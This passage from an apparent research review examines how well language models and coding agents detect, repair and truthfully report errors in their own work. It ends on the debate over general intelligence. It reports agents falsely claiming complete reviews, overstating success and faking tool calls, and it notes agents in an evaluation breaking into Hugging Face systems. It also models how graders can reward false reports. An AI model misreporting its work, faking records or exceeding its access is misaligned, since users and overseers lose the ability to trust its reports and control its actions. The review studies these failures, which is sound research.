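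*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that repair is the bottleneck. It also argues that self-checking cannot reveal errors in a solution's plan. For example, if a car travels 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h, a solution might give the average speed as (30 + 60)/2 = 45 km/h. The equation is true, but it doesn't give the average speed, which is 40 km/h because the 120 km journey takes three hours. The conclusion about repair may not hold for stronger models, because it rests on a single weak one, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which solved only 27.8% of the problems at the first attempt.

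### The same error in two places

A model that misses its own error may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model answers. The relabelling experiment described at the start uses the same idea with agents.

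The simplest part of the benchmark has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Another 1,313 items are school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The last 448 are harder mathematics solutions with real mistakes by language models. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's own reply}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

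On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57.2%.

| Model and questions | Corrected in user's message (%) | Corrected in own reply (%) | Blind spot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, trivial | 82.2 | 69.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, school mathematics | 88.4 | 32.8 | 62.9 |
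| Claude 3.5 Haiku, harder mathematics | 38.2 | 8.0 | 78.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, trivial | 99.7 | 42.7 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, school mathematics | 97.4 | 65.5 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, harder mathematics | 87.7 | 57.6 | 34.4 |

The blind spot averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 64.5% across fourteen open models that do not reason at length before answering.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3%. The share of errors they corrected in their own replies rose from 50% to 96% on the trivial questions, from 18% to 80% on school mathematics and from 20% to 50% on the harder problems. Tsui concludes that the ability to correct these errors was present but inactive. For planted errors, this is good evidence against the middle form of the critics' claim, because adding "Wait" cannot supply arithmetic that the models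 lack.

It is less clear why the models don't point out their mistakes without the prompt. A model may stop after "The answer is 3" because the reply looks complete, whereas it has to write something in response to a user. "Wait" forces the model to continue and also suggests that something is wrong. "But" and "However" suggest the same and also worked, though less well. Testing a neutral word would show how much of the effect comes from continuing alone.

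The benchmark also shares a weakness with the early studies that used an answer key. Every item contains an error, so a model that objected to everything could fix answers without any risk of spoiling a correct one. Anyone who wants to add "Wait" to every reply should first add it to correct answers and count how many the model changes.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Developers fine-tune models on polished answers, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. In five common datasets of this kind, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

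To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning-model output, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Some of this reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting users' errors on two of the three sets. But on school mathematics, it corrected 36% of the errors in its own replies, up from 2%. Tsui also altered the part of the model's internal activity that distinguishes its own text from a user's. Without any change to the wording, this raised the correction rate from the original 2% to as much as 31%, while a random alteration of the same size had almost no effect.

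### Planted errors and natural ones

A planted error is usually one that the model would not have made. Any of these models can add 1 + 1, so a planted answer of 3 conflicts with the answer it would compute. A natural error comes from the same training that the model relies on to check it.

Tsui also gave three small models their own uncorrected errors, this time in the user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share that the models had the knowledge to catch. The bound may be slightly too high, because some of the corrections may have been luck. Giving the models the same problems again without the wrong answers would show how many.

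These models, then, also missed most of their uncorrected errors when the errors appeared to be someone else's. The 64.5% figure covers errors of a kind the models can mostly recognise, and it does not estimate how often they miss errors in ordinary use. But the natural sample is also biased, because it excludes every mistake a model caught while writing.

The position of a planted error also matters. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites Li's finding that models' success at correcting an error does not rise or fall steadily with the error's depth in the reasoning. A test that plants every error at the same depth could therefore give a misleading rate.

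### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models have a small blind spot on Tsui's test, and some correct their own errors more often than a user's. DeepSeek-R1-0528 corrected 91% of the errors in its own text, while DeepSeek-V3-0324, which doesn't use long reasoning, corrected 57%. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3-0324's rate to 90%.

To find out whether reasoning models also catch natural errors, researchers count how often the models backtrack in their written reasoning. The word "wait" alone is a poor sign of backtracking, because a model may write it before checking something that turns out to be right. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts admissions of error and changes of strategy but excludes comparisons between two valid approaches. Its definition of backtracking still includes "let me re-read the problem", which may not lead to a correction.

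Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight open reasoning models. They had a language model mark each point where a solution reached a possible answer, and they called the text between one possible answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total length but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

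The 2% figure understates how well the models corrected their mistakes. Many reflections follow a right answer, so there is nothing to fix, and a solution can contain several reflections. In a sample of 100 solutions, the researchers found 426 possible answers, so each solution averaged about three reflections after its first answer. If 2% of those reflections fixed a mistake, that would be six or seven corrections per 100 problems. If 30 of the first answers were wrong, reflection would have corrected about a fifth of them, though it might also have changed some right answers to wrong ones.

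Kang and colleagues also count only what follows the first complete answer, so a model that notices and corrects a mistake before reaching the right answer gets credit for a correct first try. Models do make such repairs. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 solutions and found 24 with a right answer and an error in the reasoning. In eight of the 24, the model had either repaired the error before its conclusion or made it while exploring an approach the conclusion did not use.

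Other studies confirm that models' checks after a first answer often accomplish little. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the open reasoning model QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Many solutions started over without identifying why the previous attempt had failed. *FoE* (2026) found that reflection removed only a very small share of errors and became rarer and shallower in later attempts at the same problem. Liu and colleagues also describe work by Lu and others in which flawed reflection reinforced a reasoning model's errors.

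More favourable evidence comes from models that reason in internal numerical states instead of written text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which option such a model favoured at each reasoning step on multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one option and later switched to another, and 52% of those switches ended on the right answer. The abandoned option was usually the wrong one most similar in meaning to the question, which suggests that the model was moving away from a superficial match. Some of the switches that ended on a wrong answer may have abandoned the right one.

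Most of these counts come from open models released in 2025 or earlier. Companies often hide the full reasoning of the leading commercial models, so outsiders cannot count those models' repairs in the same way.

### Locating the first wrong step

Models that reason well can still be poor at finding where a solution went wrong. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the error in a mathematics solution even when they were given a correct solution for comparison. On open-ended problems from advanced mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that GPT-5 stood out at judging steps and identifying the first error, while most large open models lagged behind. The strongest models were better at finding the first error when they judged every step and testers took the first one marked wrong than when testers asked them directly where the error was.

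An error sometimes begins before the first step that looks wrong. Suppose the solution to the driving problem next gives the time for the 120 km journey as 120/45 hours, or 2 hours 40 minutes. A checker that accepted the average speed of 45 km/h may reject only this step, because the two legs take three hours in total. A model that then repairs only the rejected step keeps the faulty average. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) argues that checking each step against the accepted steps before it often leads a checker to blame a later step in this way. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a small Qwen model often identified a planted error exactly but sometimes picked a later step.

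A checker may also look only at the final answer. To test for this, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) changes a number in the middle of a correct solution but keeps the final answer. A checker that only confirms the answer will accept the altered solution, while one that reads the steps has a reason to reject it.

### Training models to catch their errors

Reinforcement learning is one remedy. In the usual version for mathematics, the model is rewarded if its final answer is right, so a solution that goes wrong and recovers gets the same reward as a flawless one. Tsui argues that this gives the model experience in correcting errors, which it can't get from polished human answers. Kumar and colleagues, whom Tsui cites, used reinforcement learning specifically to teach self-correction.

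However, a model can earn that reward by getting the first answer right, which requires no visible self-correction. Kang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned two small models on recorded solutions that contained between one and six possible answers. Training on solutions with six answers raised final accuracy by about 4 points more than training on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this difference, and later corrections for only 0.3.

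There is some evidence that the habit of correcting errors carries over to new subjects. In Tsui's experiment, the model became better at correcting errors in mathematics even though more than 98% of the fine-tuning examples came from outside mathematics. Those errors were planted, though, so the model may have learned to re-examine its text without getting better at spotting its own errors.

The other main remedy is a verifier, a second model trained to check the first one's steps. In *SAFE* (2026), a verifier checks each step against the source documents as the first model writes it, and sends back a diagnosis if the step fails. *STRIDE* (2026) lets the first model finish, finds the earliest faulty step and restarts the reasoning from there.

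Tyen and colleagues tested how well a verifier generalises to new types of puzzle. They trained a small version of PaLM 2 to locate mistakes in four of their puzzle types and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each type. It did better than the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five. Its highest score was 38%, on the shuffled-objects puzzle, where the larger model scored 18%. But the researchers estimate that a verifier has to be right about 60% to 70% of the time before using it fixes more answers than it spoils.

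As with tools, a verifier's success is evidence about the whole system, but it also shows that a model of the same general kind as the one being checked can learn to find errors.

### When checking is easier than solving

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer would not give the right answer the first time. If checking an answer means solving the problem again with the same knowledge, the second attempt has no advantage over the first.

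In some problems, however, an answer is much easier to check than to find. One example is satisfiability, or SAT, in which the solver has to make every part of a logical formula true. Take this formula:

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and } (\text{not } A \text{ or } C) \text{ and } (\text{not } B \text{ or not } C)$$

If a model proposes that A, B and C are all true, one pass through the formula shows that the last part fails. Making B false satisfies the formula. With 20 variables, there are about a million combinations to search, but checking one still takes a single pass. But if a model claims that no combination works, there is no comparably quick way to confirm it in general.

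In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the answer-review-revise test on newer models without giving them the answer key. The last two columns below show their results converted into the rates s and f from the revision formula. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and the questions from Humanity's Last Exam are multiple-choice.

| Test and model | Accuracy before and after (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) |
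|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 0 | 74 |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 → 100 | 0 | 100 |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 38 | 20 |
| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0 → 85.1 | 3 | 25 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 77 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 → 35.4 | 27 | 16 |

On SAT problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed most of its errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones. A model that just tried each problem again would probably have gotten some of those wrong, so Haiku must have been distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This is evidence against the middle form of the critics' claim for problems that provide a simple check.

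Its result on Humanity's Last Exam is very different. Accuracy rose, but the model abandoned more than three quarters of its right answers. It gained overall only because nearly 90% of its first answers were wrong, which gave it many chances to switch to a right one. The rise in accuracy could be mistaken for self-correction, when the model may mostly have been guessing again. Settling this would also require knowing how often it replaced one wrong answer with another, but the published breakdown counts those cases together with the wrong answers it kept.

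Within BBEH, revision helped more on tasks whose answers two language models rated as easier to verify. The correlation was 0.65, though the ratings may reflect those models' preferences.

The models that solve the most problems are not always the best at finding mistakes. In *PRISM-Bench* (2025), GPT-5 answered the most visual puzzles correctly (39.6%) but located the first wrong step in only 52.6% of flawed solutions. SkyWork-R1V3-38B, which answered fewer puzzles correctly, located it in 62.3%. The models gave these answers without reasoning first, which the researchers say made little difference to accuracy. The test supplied the flawed solutions, so a high score shows that a model is good at checking, but not that it would notice the same mistake in its own work.

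## Testing whether agents catch and report faults in their own work

An agent with a command line can check its work by compiling a program, running it on a sample input or opening the file it has just written, instead of relying on rereading. Someone who delegates a task to the agent needs these checks to expose faulty work. They also need the agent's final message to describe truthfully what it did, because they may never look at the record of its steps.

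### Replaying the first complete solution

Agents often change their work several times, so an earlier check can't be judged by the final result. Luo and colleagues therefore reconstructed the work from the point when the agent first had something to check. They used TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks with an automatic grader. Language models read the record of each run and marked the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution it could have submitted. The researchers then repeated the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and graded the result.

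In one task, GLM-5.2 had to finish a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. The replay showed that its first complete proof was wrong. GLM-5.2 never saw the grade from the replay, but it ran the compiler, which rejected the proof. The model then corrected the faulty step, recompiled without errors and stopped. The grader accepted the final version, so the run counts as one in which the model detected and repaired an error.

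The study covered six Qwen models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. Each model attempted each task three times. These are the averages over the ten models.

| Measure | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5 |
| Faulty solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.4 |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.3 |
| Error signals that were right | 92.7 |
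| Passed solutions that were correct | 51.5 |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired by the end | 49.4 |

An error signal is therefore good evidence of a fault, but a solution that passes the checks may well be faulty too. About 32% of first solutions were correct. Out of 100 solutions, the checks would pass about 29 of the 32 correct ones and 26 of the 68 faulty ones, so only about 53% of the solutions that pass would be correct. These figures are only illustrative, because averages over ten models do not combine exactly.

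A pass was right only about half the time partly because the tasks were hard. If 80 of the 100 first solutions had been correct, the same checks would have passed 72 correct solutions and 8 faulty ones, so 90% of passes would have been right. The checks separate good work from bad fairly well. They flagged 61% of faulty solutions and at most 10% of correct ones, a gap of more than 50 points. In Cacioli's battery, where models had no tools, the largest average gap between the rates of withdrawing wrong and right answers was 39 points. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but for the model and its tools together, this is evidence against the middle form of the critics' claim.

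### What the averages hide

| Model | First solution correct (%) | Final solution correct (%) | Faulty solutions exposed (%) | Exposed errors repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 26.6 | 69.8 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0 | 56.9 | 63.4 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 67.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8 | 78.7 | 53.8 | 75.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 77.5 | 57.8 | 71.2 |
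| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 78.7 | 49.6 | 75.5 |

The agents that solved the most tasks exposed the smallest shares of their own faulty solutions, but they are not necessarily worse at checking. Their mistakes are probably subtler, whereas weaker models make many mistakes that crash the program and so show up in any test run. Comparing the agents' checking ability would require giving them all the same faulty solutions.

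The definitions also affect the figures. The judges counted an error as detected if a command's output visibly contradicted the task, even when the agent overlooked the contradiction, so agents may never have noticed some of the errors they failed to repair. A pass could also mean very little, because a check that confirmed only that a file existed counted as one if nothing else went wrong.

The average share of correct solutions rose from 31.9% at the first complete attempt to 57.3% at the end. For the stronger agents, repairing the errors their checks exposed explains only part of this gain. Out of 100 first solutions by GPT-5.5, about 51 were faulty. Its checks exposed errors in 25 of those, and it repaired 19. Yet the number of correct solutions rose by 29, so roughly ten more faulty solutions became correct even though the first checks had exposed no error in them. The same calculation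 gives about 17 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and none for Qwen3.5-9B.

Some of these agents may have found the fault by thinking again. Others may have been improving a draft, since the judges marked the first complete attempt whether or not the agent considered it finished. The estimate that agents catch and fix about 30% of their faulty solutions covers only the first round of checks. GPT-5.5 eventually corrected at least 57% of its faulty solutions.

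All ten agents ran in the same harness, Terminus-2, which gives a model one terminal and prompts it at each turn for an analysis, a plan and some commands. Its basic instructions do not tell the model to test its work, so Luo and colleagues argue that the habit of checking does not come from the harness alone. That is reasonable, but a harness with a test suite or a second reviewer could change how many errors the checks expose, and a study with one harness cannot measure by how much.

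### Learning from another model's checks

In the training experiment mentioned at the start of this report, Luo and colleagues let a Qwen model work until it had a complete solution. GLM-5.2 then took over, tested the solution and repaired it if necessary. The researchers kept only the runs that succeeded and trained the Qwen model to reproduce GLM-5.2's part.

Training the same models on complete GLM-5.2 runs of the same tasks raised success on TerminalBench by 1 to 9 points, compared with 10 to 17 points for training on the checks. On a separate set of repairs to real software projects, training on complete runs lowered success by 6 to 26 points, while training on the checks changed it by −2 to +4 points.

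Of the average gain of 12.7 points, 5.5 came from better first solutions and 7.2 from improvement after the first solution, when checking begins. The trained models also spoiled correct work in fewer than 2% of runs. These figures do not show how much of the later improvement came from detecting faults better and how much from repairing them better.

In another experiment, the smallest model learned more when GLM-5.2 continued from the small model's own attempts than when it continued from GLM-5.2's attempts, finishing with 33.3% compared with 29.2%. This difference is tentative because each result is based on three evaluation runs. A plausible explanation is that a model that practises on another model's mistakes may never see the kinds it makes itself.

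### Agents' predictions of their own success

A user could save a lot of time if an agent's confidence showed which results needed a closer look. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 software tasks. An agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to a program). A fresh copy of the same model, which could not run the code, then read the task, the patch and the surrounding code, and estimated the probability that the patch worked.

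Other copies made an estimate before any attempt at the task. Another group reviewed the patch with instructions to look for bugs rather than confirm that it was correct. The last three columns show how well each kind of estimate discriminates, measured by AUROC.

| Model | Actual success (%) | Predicted after ordinary review (%) | Before the attempt | Ordinary review | Bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
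| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 77 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 61 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and their ordinary reviews barely separated working patches from failing ones. The estimates made before the attempt did slightly better in all three models despite using less information, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewing model more confident and leads it to give less weight to the difficulty of the task.

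The bug hunt reduced overconfidence. For example, one patch that failed had added a single line to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer found the line sensible and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug hunter followed the data further, saw that a later function would drop the identifier, and put the chance at 25%.

Lower estimates help find errors only if they fall further for failing patches than for working ones. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on failing ones, so looking for bugs made it more pessimistic but no better at telling the two apart. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failing ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 5 and 18. This looks like a real improvement in judgement for those two models, but again the sample is too small to be sure.

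Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents to estimate their chance of success while they were working. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. The drop didn't help identify failing runs, because confidence fell slightly more in runs that succeeded. When a copy of the same model saw only the finished patch, its average estimate was 61%. The estimates seem to depend more on what the model is looking at than on how well the work is going.

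These three models are no longer current. The reviewers were also not allowed to run code, so the test measures how well they judge it by reading. This may explain why they were so much worse than the agents on TerminalBench at telling correct work from faulty work. In everyday use, an agent that can run its patch should do so before reporting how confident it is.

### Did the agent do what it says it did?

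An agent can also mislead a user about the checking it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench to measure this. It has five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service, a decision on whether payment software is ready for release, and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each task asks the agent for a short report that states how it scoped its review. The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each set of files.

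The files fit within the context window of every commercial model tested. Those models ran in their makers' own command-line products, while four open models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The prompts did not encourage the agents to lie or cut corners.

A program checked the record of each run and counted a file as touched if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file. This standard is generous, because an agent could touch a file without reading most of it. When an agent had left files untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the list of those files and classified it by whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review.

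Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading, meaning that it made a false claim or did not mention the untouched files.

| Model | Incomplete runs (%) | False claim, among incomplete runs (%) | Gap unmentioned (%) | Gap admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59 | 0 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74 | 2 | 25 |
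| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64 | 19 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 58 | 37 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 10 | 66 | 24 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 52 | 13 | 35 |
| All twelve models | 68 | 53 | 28 | 20 |

Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read all 221 modules of the payment software and that this was "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them, and its review missed a defect in one of those 46.

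Unmentioned gaps are harder to judge than false claims. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them. Many users would not notice that compiling a file is different from reading it, though a careful reader would. Leaving a file unread can also be sensible in a security audit, where a search may find the risky parts faster. The 53% of incomplete runs that made an explicit false claim are therefore firmer evidence than the 80% that either made one or did not mention the gap.

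Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict all eight times for 91% of the incomplete runs, so its verdicts were consistent, though not necessarily correct. The rates also should not be applied to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and scattered the evidence because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### What a false claim hides

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The difference is best explained by which lines the agents had read. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

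Agents that admitted a gap did worst, missing 76.8% of the defects. Many of those admissions came from the review of proofs, where the defects were hardest to find. The admissions are still useful, because a user who knows that an agent skipped 113 proofs can ask it to review them or give them to someone else. The user has no reason to do either if the agent falsely claims to have reviewed them.

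A model can also read a defect without noticing it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked whether it could be approved. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly, as in a standard version of the argument, and then reported that it had checked the proof line by line. The model seems to have recognised a familiar proof and described that instead. This is Smyth and colleagues' interpretation, but it would explain how an agent could sincerely claim a check it did not carry out.

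In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required six Claude and GPT models to hand parts of the work to subagents or forbade them to do so. Subagents are additional copies that report back to the main agent. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 87% to 97%, and the share of defects reported rose from 50% to 70%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

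Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty. A user would still be better off with subagents, because incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, which reduced misleading reports from about 46% of all runs to 30%. With subagents, the main agent may have less information about what the review left out, since it sees a subagent's summary and may not see every file the subagent opened. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

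### Reports from real projects

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines reports from ordinary work, using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents. Of 435 annotated reports, each from a different session, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, defined as a claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not fully support.

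This is broader than an overclaim in OverclaimBench. In one report, an agent said a list had infinite scrolling when it had instead built a button that loads more entries. Such an error may do the user little harm. The sample also comes from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so 37.2% does not describe all coding agents.

To learn what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues examined a separate group of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. Some claims belong to more than one category.

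| Kind of claim | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3 | The agent reports "Done", but it has pushed the changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13.3 | The agent reports 14 pending tasks when its own listing shows ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4 | The agent presents a guess about silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3 | The agent reports that a new fix is running well, but the health check was for the old version |

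Agents that made false claims had often done real work as well. The agent that pushed its changes to the wrong place had merged them correctly and passed 225 tests. Another agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt, in conditions the test had not covered.

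After a challenge, the exchange continued for a median of three more user turns and about six minutes of recorded agent time. The means were 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes. These figures exclude false claims that users didn't notice, which could do more harm in the long run.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector from GPT-6 Astra. It breaks a report into separate claims and compares each with the agent's earlier records, looking for the kinds of error in the table. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

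A current model can therefore find most false claims in an agent's report if it has the records and a method. The result does not show that GPT-6 Astra would find them in its own reports, since the tendency of models to miss errors in their own text might interfere.

### What developers report

Developers publish some evidence of their own in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false completion claims in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. OpenAI also found that, as a coding agent, GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does.

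Developers report very low rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI measured several kinds in its own employees' coding tasks, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the highest charted rate as about 0.25% of tasks. *Section 4a*, an outside reader's notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate below 0.0002% of monitored completions for dishonest behaviour such as faking a trial run.

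These figures measure something different from the 37.2% from real projects, so the two do not conflict. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long task can contain hundreds. Developers' monitoring is also designed to detect misaligned or dishonest behaviour, and might not flag an agent that miscounts its files or declares a job finished too early. To make the figures comparable, a developer would have to check every claim in a random sample of final reports against the records.

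Improvements in factual accuracy may not extend to an agent's reports of its own work. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 at avoiding invented facts. Yet on OverclaimBench, Sonnet 5 made an explicit false claim in 64% of its incomplete reviews. The benchmark did not include Sonnet 4.6, so it cannot show whether Sonnet 5's reporting improved.

### Why agents report work they did not do

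If an agent noticed a problem in its work and overclaimed instead of disclosing it, that is a serious fault in a product, but it does not support the critics' claim that the system lacks the means to recognise its errors.

In many of the cases from real projects, the agent seems not to have noticed its error. It had made a change, run a narrow check and assumed the rest was correct. After a challenge, agents made a median of 19 tool calls before they had dealt with the problem. Some of those calls were repairs, but often the agent first had to look for evidence it had never gathered. It may not have known that its claim was false, though it should not have made the claim without that evidence.

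OverclaimBench makes that explanation less convincing, because the record of which files the agent opened is already in its context. Claude Sonnet 5 can hardly have lost count when it opened one proof and claimed 240. In another run of the same task, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and gave the number from each folder. So a model can, at least sometimes, keep track of its reading and disclose the result. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, which suggests that it registered its uncertainty but didn't disclose it.

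Even so, a model does not always use the information in its context. An agent may write its report from a general impression of having reviewed the files, without checking the report against the record in its context. This failure lies somewhere between not noticing a fault and not disclosing it.

Training could encourage either failure. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may reward reports that look complete, much as right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing. Suppose that a grader gives 1 point for a report of a complete review and d points for a report that admits a gap. The grader checks the records of a share q of the runs and gives nothing for a false claim it discovers. The expected scores for an agent that has left files unread are

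$$\text{claim a complete review: } 1-q, \qquad \text{admit the gap: } d$$

Suppose a false claim of success earns 1 point if the grader doesn't check the run and 0 if it does, while admitting a fault earns d points, where d is less than 1. If the grader checks a fraction q of the runs, admitting the fault scores higher on average only when q is greater than 1 − d. For example, if an admission earns 0.6 points, the grader has to check more than 40% of the runs. A grader that reads only the final report never checks the run, so the false claim always scores higher.

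Smyth and colleagues also consider a more innocent explanation. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, doing the work and claiming to have done it would always have occurred together in training. The model would start reporting work it hadn't done only later, on tasks long enough to make the work demanding. They did not test either explanation.

OpenAI's experience offers some support for the first. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by its older model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it left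 a possible task unfinished.

Letting graders read the records would reduce the incentive, but agents might then learn to falsify them. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR that found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records.

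A small change to OverclaimBench could help distinguish between the explanations. Just before the agent writes its report, the harness could show it a list of the files it has not opened. If false claims nearly disappeared, most of them would have come from agents that had lost track of their work or had not consulted the record. If agents still claimed complete reviews after seeing the list, the fault would be a failure to disclose gaps they had been shown. The list might also prompt some agents to read the unopened files, so the researchers would need to record that outcome separately.

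## What the gaps mean for claims of general intelligence

Whether a system with these gaps could still be generally intelligent depends on what general intelligence requires, and people who disagree about whether current systems qualify also disagree about those requirements.

### The case that it has already arrived

In February 2026, Nature published a Comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current language models are already generally intelligent. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They look for breadth across several domains and depth within each, and judge how much is enough by looking at people, the clear case of general intelligence. A pocket calculator doesn't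 qualify because it has depth in only one domain.

Chen's group judges machines by what they do, as we usually judge people. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the group's three tiers of evidence: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. The group argues that leading models meet the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than that.

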